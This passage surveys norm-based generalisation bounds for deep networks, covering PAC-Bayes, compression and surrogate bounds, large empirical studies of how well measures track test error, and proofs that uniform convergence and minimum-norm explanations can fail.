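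"Generalization in Deep Networks: The Role of Distance from Initialization" proves a bound on the Rademacher complexity of networks without ReLUs at distance r from initialization. The bound doesn't depend on width, apart from logarithmic factors, but it still contains (r + 1)^L, where L is the number of layers. For r = 5 and five layers, that term is 7,776. The paper leaves open whether the result extends to ReLU networks and whether distance is enough to explain generalisation.

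Measuring from the initial weights also means that norms and margins no longer cancel exactly. As the trained weights grow, the initial weights become negligible in comparison, and the distance approaches the full norm. A network trained with cross-entropy for long enough would lose the advantage of measuring from the initial weights, so a plateau does help with this type of bound.

### Norm bounds in 2026

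Recent work has made the bounds more flexible, but *Generalization Bounds for Neural Networks with Sparse Connectivity* (2026) reports that most norm-based results still depend on the product over layers, which remains the main obstacle. It also cites non-vacuous PAC-Bayes bounds based on Frobenius norms, but only for two-layer networks. *Pointwise Generalization in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) derives bounds from the features a trained network computes and shows that these bounds can be exponentially smaller than the product.

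In *Towards A Unified PAC-Bayesian Framework for Norm-based Generalization Bounds*, Yi, Jin and colleagues (2026) adapt the noise to the network's sensitivity instead of adding equal noise to every weight. They describe this sensitivity with a matrix S, chosen so that noise u changes no output score by more than ‖Su‖, and then calculate the best noise for that S. This noise is weak in directions that strongly affect the output and strong elsewhere.

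Different forms of S give different bounds. If only as many directions matter as there are classes, the number of classes replaces the factor h ln(Lh) in the 2017 bound. This lowers 7,200 to about 720 for the ten-layer example with ten classes. But the inequality for S has to hold for every input, so noise in all other directions must leave the output completely unchanged. An ordinary network doesn't guarantee this. For networks without such structure, Yi and colleagues use a version with h² in place of h ln(Lh), which is looser than the 2017 bound for wide layers. Both versions keep the product of spectral norms. In networks with skip connections, each spectral norm in the product increases by 1, which would raise the product from 1,024 to 59,049.

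Sakai and Imaizumi (2026), in *Spectrum-Adaptive Generalization Bounds for Trained Deep Transformers*, measure each weight matrix by its singular values, the factors by which it stretches its main directions. They raise each nonzero singular value to a power p between 0 and 2 and add the results. With p = 2 the sum is the squared Frobenius norm, and with p = 0 it is the rank, the number of nonzero singular values. A matrix with singular values 1, 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001 has rank 4, but p = 1 gives 1.111. The bound holds for all choices of p simultaneously, so one can pick the best p for each matrix after training.

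The choice of p also affects how strongly the bound depends on depth. Earlier transformer bounds contain a factor C^L, where C reflects the spectral norms of a layer and L is the number of layers. The new bound replaces this factor with C^(Lp/(p+2)). With C = 2 and 12 layers, the old factor is 4,096, and the new one is 64 for p = 2 and 1 for p = 0.

Sakai and Imaizumi computed the leading factors of their bound for published BERT models of various sizes. These factors grew more slowly with depth and width than those in an earlier norm bound. But the best choice was p = 0 for every matrix in every model. One reason is that BERT's design limits the attention matrices to rank 64. For the feedforward matrices, whose singular values decrease slowly, the extra factors for depth and width outweighed any gain from a higher p.

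On real transformer weights, the best bound in a family ranging from rank-based to norm-based made almost no use of the norm. If the matrices have full rank, its leading factor is N√L for L layers of width N. This is the square root of the number of weights in one N-by-N matrix per layer, so the bound again depends on the number of weights. For 12 layers of width 768, offsetting this factor would take about 7 million examples, before constants and logarithms. Sakai and Imaizumi expect the full bounds to be vacuous for models of this size. Their theorem also covers only a simplified transformer, without skip connections or multiple attention heads.

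Norms can contribute to a useful guarantee in small, well-understood tasks. *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (2026) studies transformers that learn functions of a few bits. Lintilhac and Shaikh build a transformer by hand for the target function and calculate its weight norm and the sharpness of its loss. They then assume that training finds a solution with no higher norm or sharpness. In their experiments, both were about two orders of magnitude lower in the trained networks than in the hand-built ones.

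One of their tasks combines ten parities of two bits each, on 20-bit inputs. If they estimate one sharpness term numerically, the bound is non-vacuous with 8,192 examples. If they use a formula for that term too, the bound becomes non-vacuous only at about 2 billion examples, although there are only about a million different inputs.

### Bounds that do not use norms

For language models, the non-vacuous bounds come from elsewhere. Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain (2026), in *Bound to Disagree*, list norm-based bounds as easy to compute but generally vacuous, and describe several alternatives. One of them, model compression, uses the number of bits needed to store a model. If a compressed model takes up b bits and the loss lies between 0 and 1, the gap between its test and training loss is at most about

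$$\sqrt{\frac{b\ln 2 + \ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

Stored at 16 bits per weight, a GPT-2 with 124 million weights takes about 2 billion bits. With a million training examples, the compression bound on the gap between training and test error is then 26. If 100,000 bits are enough to describe the model, the bound falls to 0.19. Lotfi and colleagues made this kind of compression possible in 2024 by restricting training to a small set of low-rank changes and rounding the numbers that describe them. Their guarantee applies only to the compressed model.

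Bazinet and colleagues extend guarantees of this kind to the original network. They train a simpler surrogate model that has a good bound, then check how often the two models disagree on unlabelled examples that neither saw in training. The original can be wrong only where the surrogate is wrong or the two disagree, so if the surrogate's error is at most 10% and the disagreement at most 5%, the original's error is at most 15%. The method gave non-vacuous bounds for a ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, and for DistilBERT and GPT-2 on Amazon reviews.

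The method needs extra data, and if those data were labelled, one could measure the test error directly. It also does not explain why a simple model can imitate the network so well. But it works for any network and any training procedure, and the guarantee does not depend on whether the weight norm levelled off or kept growing.

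## Do measured norms track test error?

A vacuous bound can still be informative if it ranks networks correctly. Bounds of 7,200 and 5,000 guarantee nothing about the two networks they apply to, but if networks with smaller bounds usually predict better, then the norms in those bounds are related to generalisation. Researchers have tested this by training many networks and comparing their norms with their measured generalisation gaps.

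### Comparing norms at a fixed margin

Under cross-entropy, the raw norm depends mostly on how long the network was trained, so in their 2017 experiments Neyshabur and colleagues compared norms only relative to the margin.

The smallest margin in a training set depends on a single example, so Neyshabur and colleagues used the margin that 5% of the examples fall below. Percentages between 0.1 and 10 gave similar results. Later studies stopped every run at the same margin or training loss, which serves the same purpose. With two classes, for example, a cross-entropy of 0.01 corresponds to a margin of about 4.6.

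### True and random labels

Norms are most useful for distinguishing networks trained on true labels from networks trained on random ones. Neyshabur and colleagues trained a VGG network to zero training error on subsets of CIFAR-10, using true labels in some runs and random labels in others. If the low-norm proposal is right, the networks trained on random labels should need a larger norm to reach the same margin. The difference should also grow with more data, because the network has to memorise each extra random label, while an extra true label mostly follows a pattern it has already learned.

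Both predictions held for all four measures tested: the product of the layers' Frobenius norms, the product of their spectral norms, and two path norms, each relative to the margin. The difference widened most clearly for the Frobenius product and for the path norm based on squared weights.

In another experiment, every network trained on the same 10,000 correctly labelled images, plus a "confusion set" of images with random labels. All the networks classified the 10,000 images correctly, but test error and the norms both rose with the size of the confusion set. The norms therefore distinguished networks with low test error from those with high test error, even though all had fit the same correctly labelled images. But the high test error came from memorising random labels as well, so this largely repeats the earlier comparison. *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* (Jiang,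 Neyshabur and colleagues, 2019) warns that varying the share of random labels changes the data artificially, and that conclusions from such tests may not carry over to ordinary training.

Changing the width of a network avoids this problem, but the norms tracked test error less well when width varied. Neyshabur and colleagues repeated the 2014 experiment in which two-layer networks predicted MNIST digits better as they got wider. All four measures fell as width increased to 128 hidden units. Beyond that, test error kept falling, but the Frobenius product and one path norm rose. The other two measures fell for longer, but only because the plots left out a factor that grows with width.

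Even the result for random labels depends on how the network is trained. Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Position*, trained ResNet-50 on 10,000 images from FashionMNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, and randomised a growing share of the labels. Under SGD with momentum, the path norm rose with the share of random labels at a learning rate of 0.1 but fell steadily at 0.001. A tenfold change in Adam's learning rate also reversed the trend.

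Normalisation layers may explain part of this. ResNet-50 normally contains batch normalisation, so its path norm can partly reflect a scale that does not affect predictions. The VGG results are therefore good evidence about one network under one training procedure, but not good evidence for a general rule that more random labels mean larger norms.

### More training data

Test error usually falls as the training set grows, and a measure that explains test error should fall with it. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, checked this on MNIST with fully connected networks of depth 5 and width 1,024. They used SGD with a batch size of 1 and stopped each run once 99% of the training examples had a margin of at least 10. With n training examples, they found:

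| Quantity | Change with n | Effect of ten times the data |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from initialisation | At least n^0.4 | At least 2.5 times as large |
| Product of spectral norms | About n | About 10 times as large |
| Spectral bounds on test error | About n^0.68 | 4.8 times as large |
| Measured test error | n^(−0.43) | Falls to 37% |

The bounds therefore get worse as the network gets better. Their exponent follows roughly from the other exponents. The product of spectral norms contributes a factor of n. The bounds also contain each layer's distance from its initial weights, which grows like n^0.4, divided by the layer's spectral norm. If the five layers share the growth of the product equally, each spectral norm grows like n^0.2, so this ratio also grows like n^0.2. Multiplying the two factors and dividing by √n gives n^0.7.

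Older bounds that count weights don't have this problem, because for a fixed network they shrink like 1/√n.

Nagarajan and Kolter tested whether the result held in other set-ups. The bounds still grew in narrower and wider networks. They also grew, like n^0.48, when the median margin replaced the margin that 99% of the examples reach. With squared loss, which has a finite minimum, the distance from initialisation grew like n^0.35 and the product of spectral norms like n^0.315. By the same arithmetic as before, the bounds would rise by only about a quarter for ten times the data. Cross-entropy may therefore make the problem worse, but it isn't the only cause.

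Batch size made the biggest difference. With batches of 32, the bounds did shrink, as n^(−0.23), while test error fell as n^(−0.44), so ten times the data lowers the bounds to 59% of their previous value and the error to 36%. But with 16,384 training examples, larger batches lowered the bounds by a factor of about 100 while test error rose slightly, so ranking the batch sizes by their bounds gave the wrong order. Hoffer and colleagues had seen the same pattern on CIFAR-10, where small batches moved the weights further and gave better predictions.

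Nagarajan and Kolter suspect that noise in small-batch updates moves the weights without changing the predictions much. They trained pairs of networks from the same initial weights on separate samples of the data. The distance between the two networks grew with n much as the distance from initialisation did. It grew just as fast when the two runs used the same examples in a different order. Yet all the networks they tested on the straight line between two trained networks had the same test error. Much of the movement therefore seems harmless, and measuring distance from a better reference point than the initial weights wouldn't exclude it from the measurement.

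### Ranking thousands of networks

Jiang and colleagues tested 40 measures on a much larger scale. They varied seven training choices: batch size, learning rate, optimiser, weight decay, depth, width and dropout, which switches off random units during training. They used three values for each and trained a convolutional network on CIFAR-10 for all 3⁷ = 2,187 combinations. Repeats and a second data set, SVHN, which contains photographs of house numbers, brought the total to more than 10,000 networks. They stopped training each network when its cross-entropy reached 0.01.

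They scored each measure by Kendall's rank correlation, which compares the networks two at a time. A measure ranks a pair correctly if the network with the higher value also has the larger generalisation gap:

$$\tau = \frac{\text{correctly ranked pairs} - \text{wrongly ranked pairs}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

A perfect measure scores 1, and random guessing scores 0. But a measure can score well by reflecting a single influential choice, such as depth. One that ranked networks perfectly by depth and otherwise at random would score 0.362. Jiang and colleagues therefore also calculated τ within groups of networks that differ in only one choice, and averaged the results over all seven choices. On this average, called Ψ, the depth measure scores only 0.11.

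| Measure | τ over all networks | Ψ | Only learning rate varies | Only dropout varies | Only depth varies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight norm | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.17 | −0.52 | 0.33 |
| Distance from initialisation | −0.26 | −0.34 | −0.72 | −0.83 | 0.53 |
| Spectral bound | −0.54 | −0.43 | −0.67 | −0.76 | −0.91 |
| Path norm | 0.37 | 0.31 | 0.05 | 0.27 | 0.93 |
| Sharpness relative to weight size | 0.48 | 0.52 | 0.76 | 0.15 | 0.82 |

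The spectral bound ranked about 77% of the pairs wrongly. It grows quickly with depth, while the deeper networks in this study had smaller gaps. The weight norm ranked 54% of the pairs correctly, barely better than guessing. The small differences in training loss that remained after the runs stopped predicted the gap better (τ = 0.15).

Distance from initialisation predicted the generalisation gap poorly when the learning rate or dropout varied. More dropout narrowed the gap but came with larger norms. Distance and the gap were still negatively correlated among networks trained without weight decay, so weight decay doesn't explain the failure.

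The path norm did much better than the other norms, mostly because it ranked networks of different depths correctly. The best measure in the table is based on sharpness, defined here by the smallest change to the weights, relative to their size, that raises the training error to 10%.

Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues objected in *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (2020) that averages hide failures, and argued that a theory of generalisation should be judged by its worst prediction. They compared pairs of configurations that differ in one choice, such as two layers against three. They trained ten networks per configuration and counted how often each measure ranked the pair wrongly. Each of the 24 measures they tested was always wrong for at least one pair.

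This is a severe standard, since one bad case among thousands is enough to fail. The results for single choices are more informative:

- **Training set size.** Most measures moved in the right direction.
- **Learning rate.** Norm measures did better than the others.
- **Depth.** Every measure failed somewhere, and many failed in most comparisons.
- **Width.** Only 328 of 4,000 comparisons showed a difference in test error larger than the noise, and no measure was reliable on those.

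Dziugaite and colleagues tested the effect of training set size differently from Nagarajan and Kolter, so their results conflict less than they seem to. Dziugaite and colleagues checked only whether a measure changed in the same direction as the error. Nagarajan and Kolter's bounds for batches of 32 would pass that test, although they shrank much more slowly than the error. Most of the measures also include a division by √n, which helps them fall as the training set grows. Even so, the product of Frobenius norms sometimes rose with more data, mostly in shallow, narrow networks.

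The learning-rate results are harder to reconcile with those of Jiang and colleagues, who found strong negative correlations for two norm measures. Most of the networks in that study used dropout, but Dziugaite and colleagues' networks didn't, and the two studies covered different ranges of settings. So whether a larger norm goes with better or worse predictions seems to depend on which networks are sampled.

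### Correlation and cause

Even a strong correlation wouldn't show that small norms cause good predictions. If stronger weight decay leads to a smaller norm and a smaller gap, the smaller norm might have narrowed the gap, or weight decay might have done both separately, for example by affecting how fast the weights change direction. A plot of norm against gap would look the same in both cases, but in the second, shrinking the norm some other way wouldn't narrow the gap.

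To separate these cases, Jiang and colleagues asked how much a measure reveals about the gap once up to two of the seven training choices are known. On a scale from 0 to 1, the weight norm scored 0.004, the spectral bound 0.036 and the best sharpness measure 0.054. The score ignores the direction of the relationship, so it counts the spectral bound as informative even though the bound tends to be larger when the gap is smaller. Most of that bound's information was about depth. The test can't rule out a common cause, because it leaves at least five choices uncontrolled.

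Dziugaite and colleagues use the support vector machine, a linear classifier that finds the maximum-margin separator, to show how a norm can predict test error without causing it. Its test error has a provable upper bound proportional to the length its weight vector needs for a margin of 1. But shrinking the vector after training lowers the value of the bound's formula without changing any prediction, so the formula no longer gives a valid bound. The length predicted test error only because easily separated data produce both a short vector and few errors.

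A norm can therefore track test error well as long as the training procedure stays the same, and fail to when it changes. This would explain why norms distinguish networks trained on true labels from those trained on random labels in a fixed set-up, but predict test error poorly across learning rates and batch sizes.

### Similar test error with and without a plateau

Zhang and Louis trained ResNet-50 on FashionMNIST at a learning rate of 0.01, using either SGD with momentum or Adam. The SGD run reached 100% training accuracy at about epoch 27 and the Adam run at about epoch 114. After that, the weight norm and the distance from initialisation stayed nearly constant under SGD but kept growing under Adam. Test error was similar in both runs and changed little.

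The plateau therefore had no visible benefit over continued growth. The margins also changed little late in training under either optimiser, so dividing the norm by the margin wouldn't remove the difference. This result comes from only one network on an easy data set, but it agrees with the theory that Adam keeps taking large steps when gradients are small.

The optimiser also affects how norms change with the amount of data. In the same kind of network, Zhang and Louis increased the training set from 100 to 50,000 images. Under SGD, the path norm started near 100,000 and fell steadily. Under Adam at the same learning rate, it fluctuated around 0.1. Under Adam at a tenth of that rate, it started between 100,000 and a million and fell by four orders of magnitude. Test error barely differed between the three settings.

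They suggest that the optimisers tend to reach different solutions, as happens in a simpler case. The ℓ_p norm is the p-th root of the sum of the absolute weights raised to the power p, so p = 2 gives the ordinary weight norm. In linear regression with more weights than examples, suppose training picks the solution with the smallest ℓ_p norm, for some p between 1 and 2. As the data set grows, the ℓ_r norm of that solution levels off if r is greater than 2(p − 1) and keeps changing in one direction if r is smaller. With p = 1.5, the threshold is 1, so the ordinary weight norm (r = 2) levels off. Whether a norm levels off with more data can thus depend on which norm one measures and which one training keeps small.

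Zhang and Louis also compared networks whose test errors differed by at most 1, 2 or 5 percentage points, and calculated how much each measure typically varied between them. Path norms, spectral distances and standard PAC-Bayes measures varied far more across training settings than across random seeds. Stability is a reasonable requirement for a measure, but it isn't sufficient, because the number of weights didn't vary at all and still doesn't predict test error well.

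### Measures that do better

Margins inside the network predict the generalization gap much better than norms do. Jiang, Krishnan and colleagues (2018), in *Predicting the Generalization Gap in Deep Networks with Margin Distributions*, estimated how far each training example's representation at a given layer lies from the boundary between two classes. They divided the difference between the two classes' scores by how quickly that difference changes with the layer's values. They then divided by the spread of those values over the training set, so that rescaling the weights does not change the estimate.

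A linear formula predicted each network's gap from the logarithms of 20 numbers, five summary statistics at each of four layers. For 216 convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, the formula explained 90% of the variation in the gap among networks left out of the fit. The same method applied to output margins divided by the spectral complexity of Bartlett and colleagues explained 70%. For residual networks, the new measure explained 81% on CIFAR-10 and 96% on CIFAR-100. The new measure had the advantage of using 20 numbers instead of 5, but its best four alone did about as well on the convolutional networks.

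These percentages are weaker evidence about norms than they seem. Setting the formula's coefficients requires networks with known test errors, and a measure's coefficient can be positive or negative, whichever fits. The 70% for spectrally normalised margins is therefore compatible with the spectral bound's negative rank correlation in the 2019 study. Some of the convolutional networks were also trained with 20% of their labels corrupted, and norms tend to track test error well when clean-label and corrupted-label networks are compared.

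Another alternative ignores the trained weights. Zhang and Louis recommend a PAC-Bayes bound based on the probability that a network with random weights fits the training data. If random networks often fit the data, the bound is low. In their tests, it ranked MNIST, FashionMNIST and CIFAR-10 correctly by difficulty and rose with the share of random labels. A PAC-Bayes measure based on the weight norm gave nearly identical values for all three data sets. But the random-network bound can't distinguish between optimisers, and the approximation used to compute it leaves out feature learning.

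### A limit on what any such measure can do

*Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found* (Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues, 2023) proves that no formula based only on the training set and the trained network can be close to the true test error in all cases, if the network is large enough relative to the data. Suppose there are 1,000 equally likely inputs, and a network that can label them in any way trains on 500 of them and fits them all. If its labels for the other 500 are all right, the test error is 0. If the true labels for those 500 are coin flips, the network gets about half of them wrong and the test error is about 25%. The training set and the network are identical in both cases, so the formula has to give the same value. The best compromise is 12.5%, which is off by about 12.5 percentage points either way.

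The theorem gives the same figure of one eighth when the training set is at most half as large as the VC dimension, and the failure affects at least 49% of the combinations of learning algorithm and data distribution. Gastpar and colleagues think the theorem covers bounds based on spectral, Frobenius and path norms, but they acknowledge that others may disagree.

The theorem is about all learning algorithms and distributions taken together, and most of them are very different from SGD on photographs, so a norm-based bound could still be accurate in that setting. The theorem also doesn't explain why the spectral bound ranked most pairs of networks wrongly, because it concerns only a bound's value.

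Knowing the algorithm only partly helps in finding a tight bound. Gastpar and colleagues also proved that if an algorithm learns well enough on certain kinds of problem, no bound for it can be tight on every distribution. They recommend developing bounds for specific combinations of algorithm and data.

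## Proofs that norms fall short, and their limits

The theorem of Gastpar and colleagues does not rule out a norm bound that works for gradient descent on ordinary data. Other proofs fix the algorithm and the problem, and some of them show that norm-based explanations fail even in those specific settings.

### What uniform convergence requires

For a function chosen in advance, the error on 1,000 random examples is rarely more than 5 percentage points away from the true error. Training breaks this rule because it picks a function for its good fit to those same examples. Uniform convergence solves the problem with a guarantee that holds for every function in a set H at once. With probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the training set S,

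$$\sup_{h \in H} \left| \text{test error}(h) - \text{error}_S(h) \right| \le \varepsilon$$

The generalisation gap is then at most ε for whichever function training picks from H. A smaller H allows a smaller ε. Norm bounds typically take H to be the set of networks whose norm is below some threshold, assuming that training stays within that set.

The random-label experiments showed that the bound is vacuous if H includes everything SGD could reach on arbitrary labels. H could still be the much smaller set that SGD reaches on real data. Nagarajan and Kolter proved that in some problems even the smallest possible set gives a vacuous bound.

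### A classifier with harmless noise in its weights

Their simplest example is a linear classifier with n training examples. Each input has a few signal coordinates and D noise coordinates, with D much larger than n. The signal part is 2yu, where y is the label (+1 or −1) and u is a fixed vector of length 1/√n. The noise part z consists of independent Gaussian values with variance 32/D, so its squared length is about 32.

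The weights start at zero. One gradient step with learning rate 1, taken to increase the margins, adds each training input multiplied by its label:

$$w_{\text{signal}} = 2nu, \qquad w_{\text{noise}} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} y_i z_i$$

The signal contributes 2nu · 2u = 4 to every margin. A training example also gains about 32 from its own noise, because the weights contain a copy of that noise. The noise of the other examples adds a random amount with a standard deviation of about 32√(n/D), which is about 1 for n = 1,000 and D = 1,000,000.

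| Input | From the signal | From its own noise | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training example | 4 | 32 | 36 ± 1 |
| New example | 4 | 0 | 4 ± 1 |
| Training example with its noise flipped | 4 | −32 | −28 ± 1 |

The classifier gets every training example right and only about 1 in 25,000 new examples wrong. But if the noise in every training input changes sign while the signal and label stay the same, it gets all of these altered examples wrong.

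This flipped data set, S′, causes the trouble for uniform convergence. Gaussian noise is symmetric, so S′ is as likely a training set as S. A uniform bound may ignore a fraction δ of all training sets, but it has to ignore the same ones for every classifier. With δ = 0.1, there is at most a 10% chance that it ignores S and at most a 10% chance that it ignores S′. The chances that the classifier has a test error above ε, or gets any of S′ right, are also at most 10% each. So for at least 60% of training sets, none of these things happens. The classifier learned from such a set has a test error of at most ε and an error of 1 on S′, and the bound has to cover the difference:

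$$\text{uniform bound} \ge 1 - \varepsilon$$

The argument still works if H contains only classifiers that training produces, all with test error at most ε. A norm can't help, because it can only exclude classifiers from H, and H has none with test error above ε to exclude. Nagarajan and Kolter show that bounds with a separate value for each classifier, such as one proportional to its weight norm, fail in the same way for most training sets.

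The weight norm in this example is about 6√n, mostly from noise. A standard bound for linear classifiers multiplies the weight norm by the input length and divides by the margin times √n. Here the bound is about 0.94 before constants, however large n is. Training lasts a single step, so the norm grows with the amount of data, not with training time. A norm that stops growing during training would therefore not avoid the problem.

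### Does the same thing happen in networks?

Nagarajan and Kolter found similar behaviour in a two-layer ReLU network with 100,000 hidden units. They trained it with SGD to distinguish points on two spheres in 1,000 dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.1. As the number of training examples n grew from about 4,000 to 65,000, test error fell roughly like 1/√n. They then moved every training point to the other sphere and switched its label. The new data set again had the same distribution as the original, but the network misclassified every point in it.

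The result depends on the two spheres being close together. With radii of 1 and 2, the network classified the moved points perfectly, so this argument no longer gave a lower bound on uniform convergence.

The linear example also exaggerates the gap between training and test margins, which are about 36 on training examples and 4 on new ones. In Nagarajan and Kolter's MNIST networks, the gap between average training and test margins was much smaller than the required margin of 10, and it shrank like n^(−0.33). They conjecture that deep networks learn decision boundaries that are simple overall but have tiny irregularities near the training points. The sphere experiment supports this for one artificial task, but it doesn't show how much such irregularities contribute to the failure of norm bounds on photographs.

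The conjecture would also help explain why small batches can improve predictions while making norm bounds worse, a puzzle Nagarajan discusses in *Explaining generalization in deep learning*. The extra noise from small batches may mostly add to weights that barely affect predictions on new inputs.

### Ways around the theorem

Nagarajan and Kolter don't rule out uniform convergence for training with explicit regularisation such as weight decay. This is a major exception, since most large training runs use weight decay. Their theorem also concerns one algorithm on one distribution, so it doesn't conflict with the classical result that uniform convergence is necessary for learning a class of binary classifiers under every possible distribution.

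Another gap in the argument comes from the absolute value in the definition of uniform convergence. Bartlett and Long (2020), in *Failures of model-dependent generalization bounds for least-norm interpolation*, point out that the flipped data set makes a good classifier look bad. A guarantee of good predictions only has to rule out a bad classifier that looks good on its training data, so a one-sided bound could ignore the flipped data set. Nagarajan and Kolter acknowledge this, but they show that the usual ways of turning PAC-Bayes bounds into guarantees for a single network are also two-sided, and know of no easy way to make existing tools one-sided.

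Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy (2019), in *In Defense of Uniform Convergence*, keep the two-sided bound but apply it to a simpler surrogate q instead of the learned predictor h:

$$\begin{aligned}\text{test}(h) - \text{train}(h) = {}& [\text{test}(h) - \text{test}(q)] + [\text{test}(q) - \text{train}(q)] \\ &+ [\text{train}(q) - \text{train}(h)]\end{aligned}$$

Only the middle difference needs uniform convergence. In the linear example, q could be the original classifier with its noise weights set to zero. This simplified classifier makes no errors on training or new data, so only the first difference remains, about 1 in 25,000. Nagarajan and Kolter had considered this classifier and objected that a bound on it doesn't fully explain why the original predicts well. The rest of the explanation has to come from directly calculating how rarely the noise outweighs the signal.

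Negrea and colleagues analyze a similar case in which the inputs are strings of bits. Their classifier is wrong only on the exact opposites of its training inputs, so the data set of opposites makes uniform convergence fail, just as the flipped noise did. Their surrogate averages over the classifiers that result from randomly redrawing the first k bits of every training input. With 1,000 training inputs of 100 bits each, redrawing 20 bits is enough for their formula to give a bound of about 1.4%.

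They also treat linear regression with noisy labels, where the learned predictor is the smallest weight vector that fits the data exactly. Their surrogate is the smallest vector that fits the same data with the label noise removed. They first claimed a guarantee under weaker conditions than earlier work needed, but adopted the earlier conditions after another researcher found an error. The corrected result is mainly a new proof of a known guarantee, though it also refutes the broad claim that uniform convergence is useless for predictors that fit noise. Nobody can build this surrogate from real data, because that requires knowing the true labels. The surrogate models of Bazinet and colleagues, by contrast, can be trained and tested.

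### When even a one-sided bound fails

Bartlett and Long prove a result for the same minimum-norm regression that also covers one-sided bounds. It applies to any bound computed from the learned weights, the number of examples n and the confidence level, including every bound based on the norm of the solution. The bound must be valid for a broad class of distributions and must not get much worse when the data set grows by a factor of up to two. For every such bound, there are problems with Gaussian inputs where the test loss approaches its lowest possible value at a rate of 1/√n, but for most n the bound stays above a fixed constant at least half of the time.

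The proof compares two problems that lead to the same learned weights. In the easy problem, inputs come from a Gaussian distribution in about n² dimensions and never repeat. In the hard problem, training and test inputs come from a finite list drawn from that Gaussian. If the sample contains as many draws as the list has entries, about 37% of the listed inputs appear in it exactly once. The predictor fits the noisy labels of these inputs exactly, so it repeats the label errors when the same inputs appear at test time. With label noise of variance σ², this adds at least 0.37σ² to the test loss.

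Some inputs in the hard problem appear several times. The minimum-norm solution depends only on the average label of each input, so merging the repeats doesn't change it. Bartlett and Long set the label noise in the easy problem so that its samples look exactly like merged samples from the hard one. A bound that depends only on the weights and the sample size gives the same result for both problems, so it has to be large enough for the hard one.

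This shows that the norm of a minimum-norm solution can't always certify good predictions. Minimum-norm solutions still predict very well in the easy problem, because the label noise spreads thinly over a huge number of directions that hardly affect new inputs. Tight bounds exist for this case, but they use the true spread of the inputs over those directions, which is hard to estimate from the training data. The theorem relies on noisy labels, so a norm bound could still be useful for clean data.

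### Gradient descent can prefer low rank to low norm

The results so far concern whether a norm can guarantee good predictions. In *Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning May Not Be Explainable by Norms*, Razin and Cohen (2020) consider whether gradient descent tends to find solutions with small norms. They study matrix completion, in which some entries of a matrix are known and training must fill in the rest. The model is a linear network with L layers, written as a product of weight matrices, W = W_L ⋯ W₁.

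For models with two layers, earlier researchers had conjectured that gradient descent from a small starting point finds the solution with the smallest nuclear norm, the sum of the singular values. Others have proved this in special cases. Razin and Cohen construct an example where every norm of W grows without limit instead. Three entries of a 2-by-2 matrix are known and one is missing:

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} x & 1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

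The Frobenius norm is √(x² + 2), so it is smallest at x = 0, where both singular values are 1. At x = 10, the singular values are 10.1 and 0.099. Every solution has rank 2, but as x grows, one singular value dominates and the matrix gets closer to rank 1. Its effective rank, a continuous version of rank based on the relative sizes of the singular values, falls from 2 at x = 0 to about 1.06 at x = 10. Lowering the norm therefore raises the effective rank, so a preference for small norms conflicts with a preference for low rank.

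With probability at least one half over the random starting weights, gradient flow on the squared loss follows the low-rank direction. This is because of the determinant, which for a 2-by-2 matrix is the product of the two diagonal entries minus the product of the other two. It equals −1 for every exact solution, but gradient flow can't change its sign if the starting weights are balanced, meaning that neighbouring layers have matching singular values. If the determinant starts out positive, x times the bottom-right entry must therefore stay larger than the product of the other two entries. Training pushes that product towards 1 and the bottom-right entry towards 0, so x has to go to infinity. Once the loss (half the sum of the squared errors on the known entries) has fallen to 0.00005, x is at least 98.

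Squared loss alone therefore doesn't guarantee a finite norm. Exact solutions with modest norms exist, but training can't reach them from half of the starting points.

These norms measure the product matrix W, the function the network computes, rather than its weights. With balanced layers, each singular value of a weight matrix is the L-th root of the corresponding singular value of W. If x rises from 0 to 1,000, the Frobenius norm of W rises about 700-fold, from 1.4 to 1,000. The weight norm rises from 2 to 45 with two layers, but only from 4.5 to 6.5 with ten. The weight norm of a deep network can therefore stay nearly flat while the norm of W grows very large.

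Razin and Cohen refute the claim that gradient descent on such models always minimises some norm of the learned matrix. Strictly speaking, they don't contradict the nuclear-norm conjecture, which applies only if training converges to a finite matrix. They also don't show that large norms go with good predictions, since the error on the missing entry grows without limit for any finite true value.

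They propose that gradient descent tends to minimise rank instead, and found similar behaviour in experiments with tensor factorisation, which corresponds to a certain type of non-linear network. *Understanding Deep Learning via Notions of Rank* (2024) includes this idea in a wider account of generalisation. For ordinary ReLU networks, the tendency towards low rank remains a hypothesis.

### ReLU networks that come close to the minimum norm

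The low-norm proposal is nearly right for some networks. In May 2026, Town, Lewis and colleagues proved this in *Mildly Overparameterized ReLU Networks on Orthogonal Data* for two-layer ReLU networks trained by gradient flow on squared loss. The proof requires training inputs that have length 1 and are at right angles to each other, and starting weights close to zero.

In this setting, the hidden units start to grow one at a time. Each unit stays near zero for a long time, then grows quickly and fits all the remaining examples for which it is active and has the right sign. The loss and the weight norm barely change between these jumps. A flat norm curve can therefore also mean that training has stalled and the norm will grow again.

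The smallest possible norm of a network that fits all the labels satisfies

$$\tfrac{1}{2}N_{\min}^2 = \sqrt{\sum_{y_i>0} y_i^2} + \sqrt{\sum_{y_i<0} y_i^2}$$

For 10,000 examples, half labelled +1 and half −1, the minimum of ½N² is 141, reached when one unit fits all the positive labels and another fits all the negative ones. A network with a separate unit for each example would have a ½N² of 10,000. In the process that Town and colleagues describe, each new unit fits roughly half of the remaining examples of its sign. A unit that fits k labels of size 1 adds √k to ½N², so the total is about 340. For labels of size 1, their theorem guarantees that ½N² is at most five times the minimum, or 707 here.

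This requires few hidden units. By their formula, 50 units have a better than 99% chance of fitting all the labels of the 10,000 examples. Earlier work had shown that gradient flow reaches the exact minimum if the number of units is exponential in n, and very probably misses it with fewer than about 2^n units. For any realistic width, then, the theory supports a norm close to the minimum but not exact minimisation. The norm guarantee is also asymptotic, with a failure probability that shrinks exponentially in the eighth root of the number of examples in the smaller class, which is only 5.6 for a million examples.

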